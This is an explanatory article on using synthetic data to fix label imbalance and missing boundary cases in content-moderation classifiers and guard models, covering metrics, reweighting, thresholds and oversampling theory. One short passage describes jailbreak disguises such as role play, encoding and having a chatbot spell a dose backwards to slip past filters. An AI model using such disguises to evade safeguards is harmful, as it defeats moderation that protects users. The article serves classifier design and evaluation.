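# Synthetic adversarial data for balancing labels and adding boundary cases in content-moderation classifiers

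## What are moderation classifiers, label imbalance and boundary cases?

A moderation classifier is a model that judges whether a text breaks a written policy. Social networks run these classifiers on posts, and companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. To build or test one, a developer needs example texts labeled with the correct verdict. When developers collect examples from real users, most tend to have the same verdict and few are hard to judge. Developers therefore use language models to write the missing kinds of examples, which are called synthetic data. How much this helps has to be tested, and it depends partly on what the real data lacked.

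### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest verdict is either positive, for a violating text, or negative, for an allowed one. Many classifiers return more detail. *DynaGuard* (2025), a paper on moderation models with user-defined policies, reprints a prompt for Llama Guard, Meta's family of such models. The prompt contains an instruction, a list of fifteen unsafe categories, such as "Specialized Advice", and the conversation to check. The model has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, list the violated categories on the second. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier that also attaches a confidence score to the category. An application can then block a request that scores high for cyber-abuse and send a less certain case of regulated advice to a human reviewer.

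A classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of a chatbot or agent is usually called a "guard model". For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that checks prompts, images and replies in twelve languages. Other guard models check whole conversations or the logs of agents that use tools. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models as routers that block a text, pass it or defer the decision. Many still apply a fixed list of forbidden categories, but some recent ones accept whatever policy the operator supplies at the time of use. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reviews and extends this recent work.

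### Two ways to build one

A developer can turn a language model into a moderation classifier by fine-tuning it or by prompting it. Examples matter for both methods but serve different purposes in each.

Annotators label texts according to the policy, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its classifications match the labels. OpenAI points out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a traditional classifier is not given the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the violating texts have in common and how they differ from the allowed ones. If no examples are close to the boundary between the two, the training data doesn't determine where that boundary falls. The classifier also has to be retrained when the policy changes. However, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that a large labelled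 data set reduces the effect of an occasional annotator misunderstanding the policy.

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The developer puts the policy into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the content to check, and revises the wording until the model's verdicts are right. The developer can then change the policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. But the results are sensitive to wording. Palla and colleagues cite findings that using bullet points instead of paragraphs can change a model's performance. Prompting also lacks the large set of training examples that would even out such effects. Precise rules are hard to write, too. OpenAI gave as one reason for releasing a set of ready-made policy prompts in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into such rules.

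A prompted classifier still needs examples to test its prompt, and the test results guide the prompt's revision. In *Intent-based Prompt Calibration*, Levi, Brosh and Friedmann (2024) automated this cycle. A language model writes test texts, a person or another model labels them, and the current prompt runs on them. A language model then analyses the errors and proposes a better prompt. If all the test texts are easy, every prompt scores well and there are few or no errors to analyse.

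A prompt can also include a few labelled examples, either alongside the policy or instead of it. This is still prompting, because the model's weights don't change. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on posts from the social network Bluesky. With Google's Gemini 3.5, policy instructions reached an F1 (a combined score defined below) of 0.60, and the best choice of examples reached 0.59 at roughly three times the cost.

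Neither fine-tuning nor prompting is always better. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for applying a policy supplied in the prompt. But a fine-tuned model can keep applying the policy reflected in its training data. When Majumdar and colleagues ran a Llama Guard model on random Bluesky posts, it scored 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.44. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap, presumably because the Llama Guard model had been trained to follow a different policy.

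Models like gpt-oss-safeguard involve both fine-tuning and prompting. OpenAI fine-tuned it to follow policies in general, but developers who adopt it only write a prompt, so for them it counts as prompting. Large systems may use both methods in sequence. For example, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find content in areas such as biology and self-harm, then uses a slower model to check that content against a policy.

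### Label imbalance and missing boundary cases

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website, bans it from giving medical advice, and uses a classifier to check every reply. The chatbot must not recommend a treatment or dose to a particular user, but it may explain how medicines work and send the user to a doctor or pharmacist.

| Reply | Label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| "For a chest infection like yours, take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day." | Violating | Clear |
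| "The Leeds branch opens at nine on Saturdays." | Allowed | Clear |
| "People with headaches like yours do better on two tablets than on one." | Violating | Boundary |
| "The leaflet gives two tablets as the usual adult dose. The pharmacist can say whether that suits you." | Allowed | Boundary |

A boundary case is a text whose label would change if its content or intent changed slightly. Without "like yours", the headache reply would be a general (if dubious) remark about medicine. If the second sentence of the leaflet reply were "So take two", the reply would be a recommendation. The leaflet reply is also a hard negative, an allowed text that shares its topic or vocabulary with violating ones. Some hard negatives are not boundary cases. "We stock amoxicillin in 500 mg capsules" shares several words with the prescription in the top row, but the policy clearly allows it.

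Real boundary cases look much like the invented ones. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) built a classifier for health advice and had two language models check the label of a generated exchange. In the exchange, a user asks what a vaccine adjuvant is and how it works in flu vaccines, and the reply explains this and names some adjuvants. One model at first labeled the exchange health advice and the other labeled it information. They agreed on information only after a second round of argument.

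Whether a text counts as safe or unsafe depends on the policy. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two versions of a guard model called Aegis-Guard. The Defensive version classifies borderline content marked "needs caution" as unsafe, while the Permissive version classifies it as safe.

Label imbalance means that one label is much more common than the other in a data set. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, for example, human annotators judged only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts to be unsafe. The proportion of violating texts in the traffic a classifier handles is called the prevalence, and data drawn at random from that traffic will have roughly the same proportion.

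A data set can have imbalanced labels without lacking boundary cases, and it can lack boundary cases even when its labels are balanced. A set of 1,000 replies from the pharmacy chatbot, 980 allowed and 20 violating, is badly imbalanced. Yet half of the allowed replies could be boundary cases, such as careful remarks about leaflets, and half of the violating ones could be veiled recommendations. A set of 500 outright prescriptions and 500 opening times is perfectly balanced but contains no boundary cases. A classifier could label all of these texts correctly by checking for the letters "mg", but it would then pass the headache reply, which is a violation, and flag the harmless remark about capsules.

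Label imbalance and a shortage of boundary cases therefore need different fixes. Adding more prescription examples would even out the 980 and the 20, but the classifier would learn nothing new about where the boundary is. Adding boundary cases in the old proportion of 49 to 1 would define the boundary more precisely without changing the imbalance.

The IMDB film reviews that Levi and colleagues used show both defects, in separate tasks. When the task was to detect spoilers, or content that calls for parental guidance, the great majority of reviews had the label "No". For a third task, telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, the researchers assembled a balanced test set with 250 of each. But the IMDB collection leaves out reviews with middling ratings, so lukewarm opinions were missing. The researchers had a model write 300 more reviews to test on harder cases.

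### Measuring a classifier

Suppose the pharmacy's classifier checks 1,000 new replies, of which 100 violate the policy. A confusion matrix sets its verdicts against the correct labels:

| | Violating | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Passed | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, 80 of 120, or 0.67. The false-positive rate is the share of allowed texts that the classifier wrongly flags, 40 of 900, or 0.044. The last two are easy to confuse. The 40 wrongly flagged texts are 4.4% of the allowed texts but 33% of the flagged ones, so a classifier can have a low false-positive rate even when a third of its flags are wrong.

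F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which comes to 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers. For instance, Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.12 on the random posts. Majumdar and colleagues give its F1 as 0.22, while the ordinary average would be 0.56.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 0.94 in the example, but a classifier that passed every reply would still reach 0.90. For this reason, Google advises against using accuracy for imbalanced data in its teaching material on classification metrics.

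Macro F1 is the unweighted average of each label's F1 score, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For the allowed replies, precision is 860/880 and recall is 860/900, which gives an F1 of 0.97. Averaging that with the other label's 0.73 gives a macro F1 of 0.85. The classifier that passes everything gets 0.47. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that, despite this equal weighting, macro F1 still changes with the proportions of the labels, because precision does.

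Some papers use "macro F1" for a different formula, which averages precision over the labels, averages recall over the labels, and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example, the two formulas give almost the same result (0.849 against 0.847), but they can differ widely. If only 10 of 1,000 replies are violations and a classifier flags everything except 10 of the allowed replies, the average of the two F1 scores is 0.02, while the other formula gives this useless classifier 0.51. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, recommend the average of the F1 scores, which is what "macro F1" means from here on.

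All these figures are calculated at one threshold. Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer decides how high it must be for a text to count as violating. A higher threshold tends to raise precision and lower recall. A single confusion matrix also doesn't show stability, which is how little the results vary when the developer repeats the training with another sample or random seed. A classifier may be consistent across rewordings, giving the same verdict on two phrasings of the same text, without being stable in this sense.

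### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Writers on moderation use "adversarial" in at least three senses. Levi and colleagues use it for texts that confused the current prompt, so the target is a particular classifier at a particular time. The remark about amoxicillin capsules, for example, is adversarial against a classifier that looks for "mg" and against hardly any other, and it stops being adversarial once the developer fixes the fault.

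In work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, "adversarial" describes a user who disguises a request to avoid detection. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists "adversarially augmented" prompts, which use devices such as role play and encoding, separately from boundary prompts. The separation makes sense because disguising a request doesn't make it a borderline case. If a customer gets the pharmacy's chatbot to spell out a dose backwards, anyone who reverses the letters will find an ordinary prescription, which is a clear violation.

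"Adversarial" sometimes means little more than difficult. Difficulty should be measured separately, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues do this by sampling verdicts from three models on the same text and policy. They estimate difficulty from how often the verdicts agree, regardless of what the verdict is.

From here on, an adversarial example is one written so that the current classifier is likely to misjudge it. Texts that users have altered to get past a filter are called "disguised", and hard texts are called "difficult". Adversarial examples and boundary cases overlap, because classifiers make many of their mistakes near the line. But classifiers also make obvious mistakes far from it, as with the capsules, so a developer who collects adversarial examples cannot assume that they are boundary cases.

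## Why do real data hold mostly one label and few boundary cases?

The IMDB film review dataset contains no lukewarm reviews because the researchers who assembled it left them out. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011), Maas, Daly and colleagues wanted a large test of whether a classifier can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They gathered 50,000 reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, with at most 30 per film. On IMDB's scale of 1 to 10, they counted a score of 4 or lower as unfavourable and 7 or higher as favourable. They left out reviews rated 5 or 6, following earlier studies of the task that also excluded middling ratings. Levi and colleagues say the dataset lacks ratings 4 to 7, but it does include reviews rated 4 and 7.

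A review that gives a film 5 out of 10 has no obvious right label, so leaving out such reviews makes the labels cleaner but also removes the boundary cases. The even split between labels was also a choice. Ratings in review collections are usually lopsided, as Maas and colleagues note, so a random sample would have been too.

That even split holds only for the question the researchers used to pick the reviews. A reviewer's score probably has little to do with whether the review gives away the ending. So when Levi and colleagues had a model relabel the reviews for spoilers or parental guidance, "Yes" came up at roughly its natural rate, which is low. The same happens when a company labels its logs under its moderation policy, because nobody selected the texts with that policy in mind.

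### Violations are rare

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) likewise defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content, so a post that many people see counts more.

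Random samples of posts give low figures too. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, in twelve samples covering eight languages and four countries. On average 0.7% were hate speech, with 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya. Three people labelled each tweet, so it took 720,000 judgements to find about 1,700 hateful examples.

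AI companies' traffic can be just as one-sided. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier partly from its own production data. In random samples of that data, 96.57% of the texts were safe, while self-harm accounted for 0.09% and hateful threats for 0.03%.

Boundary cases are harder to count, because nobody labels them as such. Disagreement between annotators is a rough substitute. Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators label each tweet "hateful", "offensive" or "neutral", and all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Some of the disagreements over the other 6.6% will be mistakes, or disputes about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, so the share on the boundary of hate speech is probably much smaller.

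In *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, annotators failed to reach a majority label on 1 of 30,000 random tweets. They also labelled 2,000 tweets with high scores from hate-speech classifiers and failed to reach a majority on 35, a rate about 500 times as high. So real traffic contains hard cases, but a random sample contains few of them.

Some of the hard cases that Tonneau and colleagues found among high-scoring tweets are very close to the boundary between hateful and harmless. Several harmless tweets mentioned someone else's hate speech. Another called emigration a catastrophe, and changing a few letters would have made it hateful. Many replies might have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without seeing the conversation.

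### Searching for violations distorts the sample

Since random sampling finds so few violations, people who build data sets usually search for them. Many hate-speech collections contain only tweets that match a list of known "hate words". Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* that such a collection misses all hate speech phrased in other words. A list of slurs therefore finds explicit hate speech but leaves out the veiled kind.

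User reports may have a similar effect, though the evidence is thinner. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six data sets by the share of abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. The share was 76.9% in a set of Wikipedia comments from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. That set combined a random sample with posts by users who had been reported for personal attacks and then blocked. But the share was almost the same, 75.9%, in a Twitter set that also began with a random sample. The paper leaves open whether most abuse on social media is explicit or annotators notice explicit abuse more readily.

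Sets collected by searching for topics are richer in difficult positives than the random samples. Waseem and Hovy (2016) built one Twitter set by searching for words likely to appear alongside abuse, many of them about contentious subjects. Only 44.4% of its abusive posts contained a word from the lexicon, compared with 32.7% in a set that Kumar and colleagues (2018) drew from Facebook pages on contentious topics. The rest of the abuse in both sets relied on things like sarcasm and stereotypes.

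Topic searches tend to miss harmless text on the same topics. Waseem and Hovy's dataset has plenty of veiled abuse but lacks hard negatives. It includes many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, and words like "football" and "sport" occur almost only in its abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

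A developer who already has a working classifier can use it to choose which logged texts to label, a method called active learning. Markov and colleagues selected texts that their current model scored as likely violations and texts it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. They added some random texts so that the sample also reflected ordinary traffic. The share of texts with at least one undesired label rose from 3.4% under random sampling to about 40%.

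This is probably the best way to get boundary cases out of real data, since it looks for texts the classifier is unsure about. But it depends on what the current model can recognise, so a violation that the model confidently scores as safe will turn up only among the random texts. Rare categories also stayed rare, with self-harm rising to 1.85% of the selected texts and hateful threats to 0.67%. Some subcategories still had hardly any violating examples after several rounds, so OpenAI had a language model write more.

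### Disputed texts drop out

When annotators disagree about a text, the people building the data set must either settle on a label or leave the text out. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues took a majority vote, which keeps the text but gives it the same kind of label as a clear case. Keeping only unanimous tweets would have removed 6.6% of the data. A milder rule that drops only texts without a majority label would remove 35 of the 2,000 high-scoring tweets and one of the 30,000 random tweets. Neither rule would shrink a data set much, but the texts removed are the ones most likely to be boundary cases. The IMDB corpus is an extreme example of such filtering, because its builders excluded the middle ratings in advance.

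Dropping texts with disputed labels is reasonable, because those labels may be wrong and wrong labels harm a classifier's training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, tested a version of this idea at Meta, using a model's disagreement with itself. They had a model judge each of 677 training examples six times. It was wrong all six times on 76 examples, which they called hard, and its answers were split on another 61. They then fine-tuned the model on various subsets of the examples by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

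Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.87 with all 677 examples and 0.86 without the hard ones. That difference is well within the margin of error, and it doesn't support their conclusion that removing the hard examples consistently improves performance. The 61 split examples, which the model was unsure about, gave 0.88 on their own. This is one task and one model, but the split examples did as well as the full set at less than a tenth of its size, so a developer who discarded them as unreliable would have lost the most useful part of the data.

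### Expert labels are slow and expensive

Liu and colleagues also describe how long it takes to get labels that a company trusts. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Policy teams then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months, after which the reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Those labels often need several rounds of correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

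Low prevalence makes violating texts slow and expensive to find. If reviewers label 300 random texts a week and 0.2% of the texts are violating, they will find about one violation every twelve days. Rahman and colleagues paid crowd workers about $5,000 to label 9,667 tweets, with three workers labeling each tweet, which comes to roughly 52 cents per tweet. At that price, finding 1,000 hateful tweets by random sampling would cost about $74,000 if 0.7% of tweets are hateful.

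Boundary cases probably cost more than average to label, because people have to argue about them. A team with a fixed budget can therefore label many more easy texts than hard ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which annotators agreed only moderately about statements that were mostly toxic by implication. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues held regular sessions with annotators to review ambiguous cases, and rewrote the labelling instructions afterwards.

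Label imbalance also makes it harder to check the annotators' work. Because violations are rare, annotators can miss most of them and still have a high rate of agreement with an auditor, just as a classifier can miss most of them and still have high accuracy. Markov and colleagues therefore stopped choosing texts for audit at random. For each category, they audited ten texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the model gave a probability above 50% of being undesired.

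Reviewers' training can also change how much violating content a company finds. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported increases in the prevalence of nudity, violent content and, on Facebook, bullying. It attributed them largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Some labels from before and after such a change may not be comparable, most likely those for borderline texts.

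### New policies have no history

A developer who writes a new policy has no labelled examples for it. Kath and colleagues call this the cold-start problem: a classifier needs labelled examples before it can detect anything, and moderators can't label fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that relies on past decisions. Twenty senior moderators had to label the first cases by hand, over five rounds, before the system could begin to collect more from its logs.

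Revising an old policy causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier example decides that its chatbot may no longer suggest vitamins. The prescription for amoxicillin is still a violation and the opening hours are still allowed, but labels on replies about vitamins may now be wrong, because the old policy allowed some of those replies. Labels on easy examples thus tend to stay correct after a revision, while examples near the line need checking again. In *Case as Judge*, moderators find the affected cases by keyword and by similarity of meaning, then correct their labels one by one.

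Sometimes the content changes while the policy stays the same. Bates and Gurevych (2023), in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, point out that new racial slurs and fake-news topics keep appearing, and that retraining a classifier to recognise them requires new human labels. Even a large, well-labelled data set can have no examples of slurs that appeared after it was collected.

### The skew can run either way

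Product logs are almost entirely harmless text, but research data sets can be mostly harmful text. The table gives the share of violating texts in seven of them.

| Data set | How its builders chose the texts | Violating share |
|---|---|---|
| *NaijaHate*, random sample | Random Nigerian tweets | 0.16% (hateful) |
| HateDay, by Tonneau and colleagues | Random tweets from one day | 0.7% (hateful) |
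| Kaggle's Wikipedia comments | Random comments, plus posts by blocked users | 9.6% (abusive) |
| Twitter set by Rahman and colleagues | Tweets that classifiers scored as possibly hateful | 14.1% (hateful) |
| Twitter set by Waseem and Hovy | Tweets matching query words | 35.3% (abusive) |
| Facebook set by Kumar and colleagues | Pages on topics that attract abuse | 58.1% (abusive) |
| *GMP* (2026) | Public moderation data, mixed in fixed proportions | 70% (any violation) |

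Small differences between the rows mean little, because the definitions differ and abuse is a broader category than hate speech. But the shares range from under 1% to 70%. The definitions can't account for most of that range, and the collection method matters far more.

*GMP*, a benchmark for testing moderation models, has a high share of violations by design. Its builders wanted them at three levels of difficulty and set aside 30% of the texts as safe. *Hate Lingo* (2018) studied the language of hate speech, using tweets collected by key phrase and hashtag and some from existing data sets. Annotators checked samples from its two main collections and judged 95.6% of one and 97.8% of the other to be hate speech. These tweets suit a study of hateful language, but a classifier trained on them alone would have almost no harmless examples to learn from, and in particular few that use the same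 phrases as the hateful tweets.

Taking the violating texts from research data and the allowed ones from product logs would balance the labels, but the two halves would differ in much more than whether they break the policy. Markov and colleagues had a similar problem when they added academic data to OpenAI's training set. Their model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets.

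## What does the skew do to a classifier, and why is reweighting not enough?

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, and 100 of them violate its policy. A classifier that labels every post "allowed" is 99% accurate but catches no violations. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 95%. It flags 90 of the violating posts and 495 of the allowed ones, so just 15% of its 585 flags are violations.

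On a balanced test of 100 violating and 100 allowed posts, the same classifier flags 90 of the first group and 5 of the second, so its precision is 95%. Recall and the false-positive rate each describe posts with a single label, so they don't depend on the mix of labels. Precision does. If π is the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

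*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, applies this formula to a single detector and an ensemble of several. At a prevalence of 1%, the single detector's precision is 57% and the ensemble's is 13%, because the ensemble has 9.4 times the false-positive rate. Even a very good classifier loses a lot of precision when positives are rare. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a spam filter with a false-positive rate of 0.82%, measured on balanced data. If 5% of messages are spam, its precision is 86%. If only 1% are spam, its precision would be about 55% at the same error rates.

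To reach 90% precision without losing recall, the forum's classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.1%, or ten wrong flags among 9,900 allowed posts. Most of the wrong flags are probably on hard negatives, the posts that are scarcest in a random sample.

How much precision matters depends on what mistakes cost. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, compares models by a simple cost:

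cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times as bad a missed violation is as a false alarm. Suppose the forum considers a second, more cautious classifier, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It raises about 50 false alarms and misses 40 violations, while the first raises 495 and misses 10. The second is the better choice unless λ is at least 15. But on the balanced test the first makes 15 mistakes and the second about 40, so a developer who counted mistakes on that test would pick the first. In *Safety-Flag* too, the best model changes with prevalence and λ.

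The same arithmetic applies to a prompted classifier. Its developer doesn't train on the skewed data but probably does test on it. A random sample of 300 of the forum's posts contains about three violations. If one version of the prompt catches two of them and another catches all three, their recall differs by 33 percentage points because of a single post.

### How skewed data affect training

Fine-tuning usually minimises log loss. The model computes a number *z* for each text and converts it into a score *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), the estimated probability of a violation. The loss is −log *p* for a violating text and −log(1 − *p*) for an allowed one. The derivative of the loss with respect to *z* shows how training changes the score. For an allowed text, the loss equals log(1 + e^*z*), and its derivative is *p*. For a violating text, the derivative is *p* − 1. If the label is 1 for violating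 texts and 0 for allowed ones, the derivative in both cases is the prediction minus the label.

Suppose that at the start of training all 10,000 posts score 0.5. The allowed posts push scores down with a total force of 9,900 × 0.5 = 4,950, and the violating posts push them up with a total force of 100 × 0.5 = 50. If the model can't yet tell the posts apart, scores fall until the two forces are equal, which happens when every post scores 0.01, the prevalence of violating posts. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier then labels every post "allowed".

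The same rule shows why a misjudged boundary case affects training more than an easy one. An allowed post that scores 0.6 pushes its score down with a force of 0.6, 60 times the force from one that scores 0.01. But misjudged boundary cases may be rare. If 9,800 easy posts score 0.01 and five boundary cases score 0.6, the easy posts have a combined force of 98 and the boundary cases 3. Adding 500 more boundary cases that the classifier misjudges as badly would add 300, which is the basic argument for writing hard examples instead of just more examples.

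The force depends only on the gap between score and label, so it is strongest when the label is wrong and the classifier is confidently right. If an annotator marks a plain threat as allowed and the classifier scores it 0.99, training pushes that score down almost as hard as it can. Labelling mistakes are therefore especially harmful in a set of hard examples. The force also weakens as the classifier improves, so examples that were hard for an early version may contribute little to a later one.

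### Weights, copies and thresholds

The simplest fix for label imbalance is class weighting, which multiplies the loss on each rare example by a set weight. With a weight of 99 on violating posts in the forum's data, violating and allowed posts each exert a total force of 4,950 at the start of training, so the classifier no longer drifts towards "allowed".

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* that duplicating each violating post until there are 99 copies has the same effect on the total loss as weighting it by 99. The two methods can still behave differently in practice, because training uses small batches. With 32 posts to a batch, nearly three-quarters of the batches drawn from the forum's data contain no violations. Weighting leaves those batches without violations and makes the occasional violation count heavily, whereas duplication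 spreads violations over all the batches. But a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 posts may memorise their accidental features, such as a hashtag.

A developer can also discard allowed posts until the labels balance. For the forum, this would mean discarding 9,800 of them. If 99 of the allowed posts were hard negatives, only about one of those 99 would be left.

In *TWGuard*, a study of a guard model for Taiwan, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard on 16,267 texts, of which 7.2% were violating, and separately on a balanced set of 2,336. They tested both versions on the same 665 texts. The version trained on the natural mix wrongly flagged 0.2% of the allowed texts and caught 94.0% of the violations. The balanced version wrongly flagged 0.9% and caught 96.2%. If 1% of texts were violating, precision would be about 83% for the first version and 51% for the balanced one.

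This is weaker evidence for keeping the natural mix than it looks, because the test had only 532 allowed texts and the two false-positive rates represent one mistake and five mistakes. The balanced set was also one-seventh the size of the natural one, so the result may be due more to discarding about 14,000 allowed texts than to balancing the labels.

Unlike these methods, changing the threshold requires no retraining. If the forum's classifier scores most violations around 0.2, a threshold of 0.1 will catch them but also flag more allowed posts. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of clinical risk prediction in which oversampling made the predicted probabilities less accurate without separating the two groups of patients any better. Moving the threshold gave comparable results. At least for simple models, changing the threshold may provide much of the apparent benefit of rebalancing.

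Changing the threshold doesn't change how a classifier ranks texts. If a harmless remark scores 0.7 and a veiled threat scores 0.3, no threshold can catch the threat without also flagging the remark. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish safety classifiers, describes a threshold change that raised precision while ROC AUC stayed high. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violating text scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed one, so it depends only on the ranking.

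Weighting and duplication can change the ranking, but they only reuse the posts already collected. Suppose 95 of the forum's 100 violating posts are open insults and five use coded slurs. If every violating post gets a weight of 99, insults still outnumber coded slurs by 19 to 1. None of the 100 is a veiled threat, so the classifier has no example of one at any weight. It might still catch some because of what the underlying language model learned before fine-tuning, but weighting doesn't add to that knowledge.

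### Correcting scores after balanced training

A classifier trained on balanced labels gives scores that are too high for real traffic. Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds that a text *x* is violating are

P(violating | *x*) / P(allowed | *x*) = [P(*x* | violating) / P(*x* | allowed)] × [P(violating) / P(allowed)]

The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the text is of violating posts than of allowed ones. The second is the prior odds, which are 1 in balanced training data and 1/99 on the forum. If the first factor is the same in both places, the developer can correct the classifier's odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the forum's prior odds to the training prior odds, which here is 1/99.

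For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives 1 to 11, a probability of about 0.08. A post that looked very likely to be a violation is therefore probably allowed. A post needs a training score of 0.99 to have a corrected probability of 0.5. The same correction applies if the developer used class weights instead of a balanced set.

Flagging a post is worthwhile when its corrected probability of being a violation exceeds 1/(1 + λ). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is about 0.09, which corresponds to a score of 0.91 from the balanced classifier. Because the correction preserves the order of the scores, it amounts to a principled choice of threshold.

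The correction assumes that each label has the same mix of examples in training and in use. Duplication and class weights change this mix little, but synthetic data full of boundary cases changes it a lot. Suppose the developer builds a balanced training set in which half of the posts under each label are boundary cases. On the forum, half of the violating posts are also boundary cases, but only 1% of the allowed posts are.

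A boundary post with nothing else to suggest either label scores 0.5, because the training set has as many violating boundary cases as allowed ones. The correction lowers this to 0.01. But the forum has 50 violating boundary posts and 99 allowed ones, so the true probability is 50/149, or about 0.34. A developer who trusted the correction would pass nearly all of these posts.

The developer could fix this example by correcting boundary cases and easy cases separately, but real texts don't divide cleanly into those two groups. It's safer to choose the threshold on labelled real traffic. A random sample would contain few violations, so the developer can label a larger share of the high-scoring posts and weight the results to undo the oversampling. The synthetic examples can still help the classifier rank texts, even if its scores don't translate directly into probabilities.

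### The theory of synthetic oversampling

Synthetic oversampling adds new examples of the rare label instead of copies. SMOTE, a long-established method, represents examples as lists of numbers and creates new ones between existing examples of the rare label. It therefore fills gaps between known violations but doesn't produce examples outside their range. Lyu and colleagues cite a proof that SMOTE produces hardly any examples near the edge of the region that the rare label occupies. A language model can write texts outside the range of its seed examples, but those texts may differ from real violations.

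Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation*, work out what this difference costs. Suppose there are *n*₀ real examples of the rare label and *n*₁ of the common one, and a generator writes enough to make the numbers equal. They compare the resulting classifier with the best one possible if both labels counted equally. On whichever label has the higher loss, the extra loss is at most roughly

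(*n*₁ − *n*₀)/(2*n*₁) × *B* + a variance term proportional to 1/√*n*₁

*B* is the bias, which measures how far training on synthetic violations instead of real ones would shift the classifier, and how much that shift would increase the loss. The variance term reflects chance variation in which examples are sampled. The full bound also has smaller terms that depend on the square of the bias.

For the forum, *n*₀ is 100 and *n*₁ is 9,900, so the bias is multiplied by 0.495. With 5,000 real violations, it would be multiplied by 0.25. Collecting four times as many allowed posts would halve the variance term but wouldn't reduce the bias, which depends on how realistic the generated violations are. Nakada and colleagues also study generating further examples for both labels. The variance from the synthetic texts falls in proportion to their number, but the bias stays, so past some point more text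 from the same generator is of little use.

They also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can imitate the real data with an error that falls exponentially as the number of examples in its prompt grows. But the proof shows only that such a network exists, under strong assumptions about how the data arise, not that any particular model writes realistic violations.

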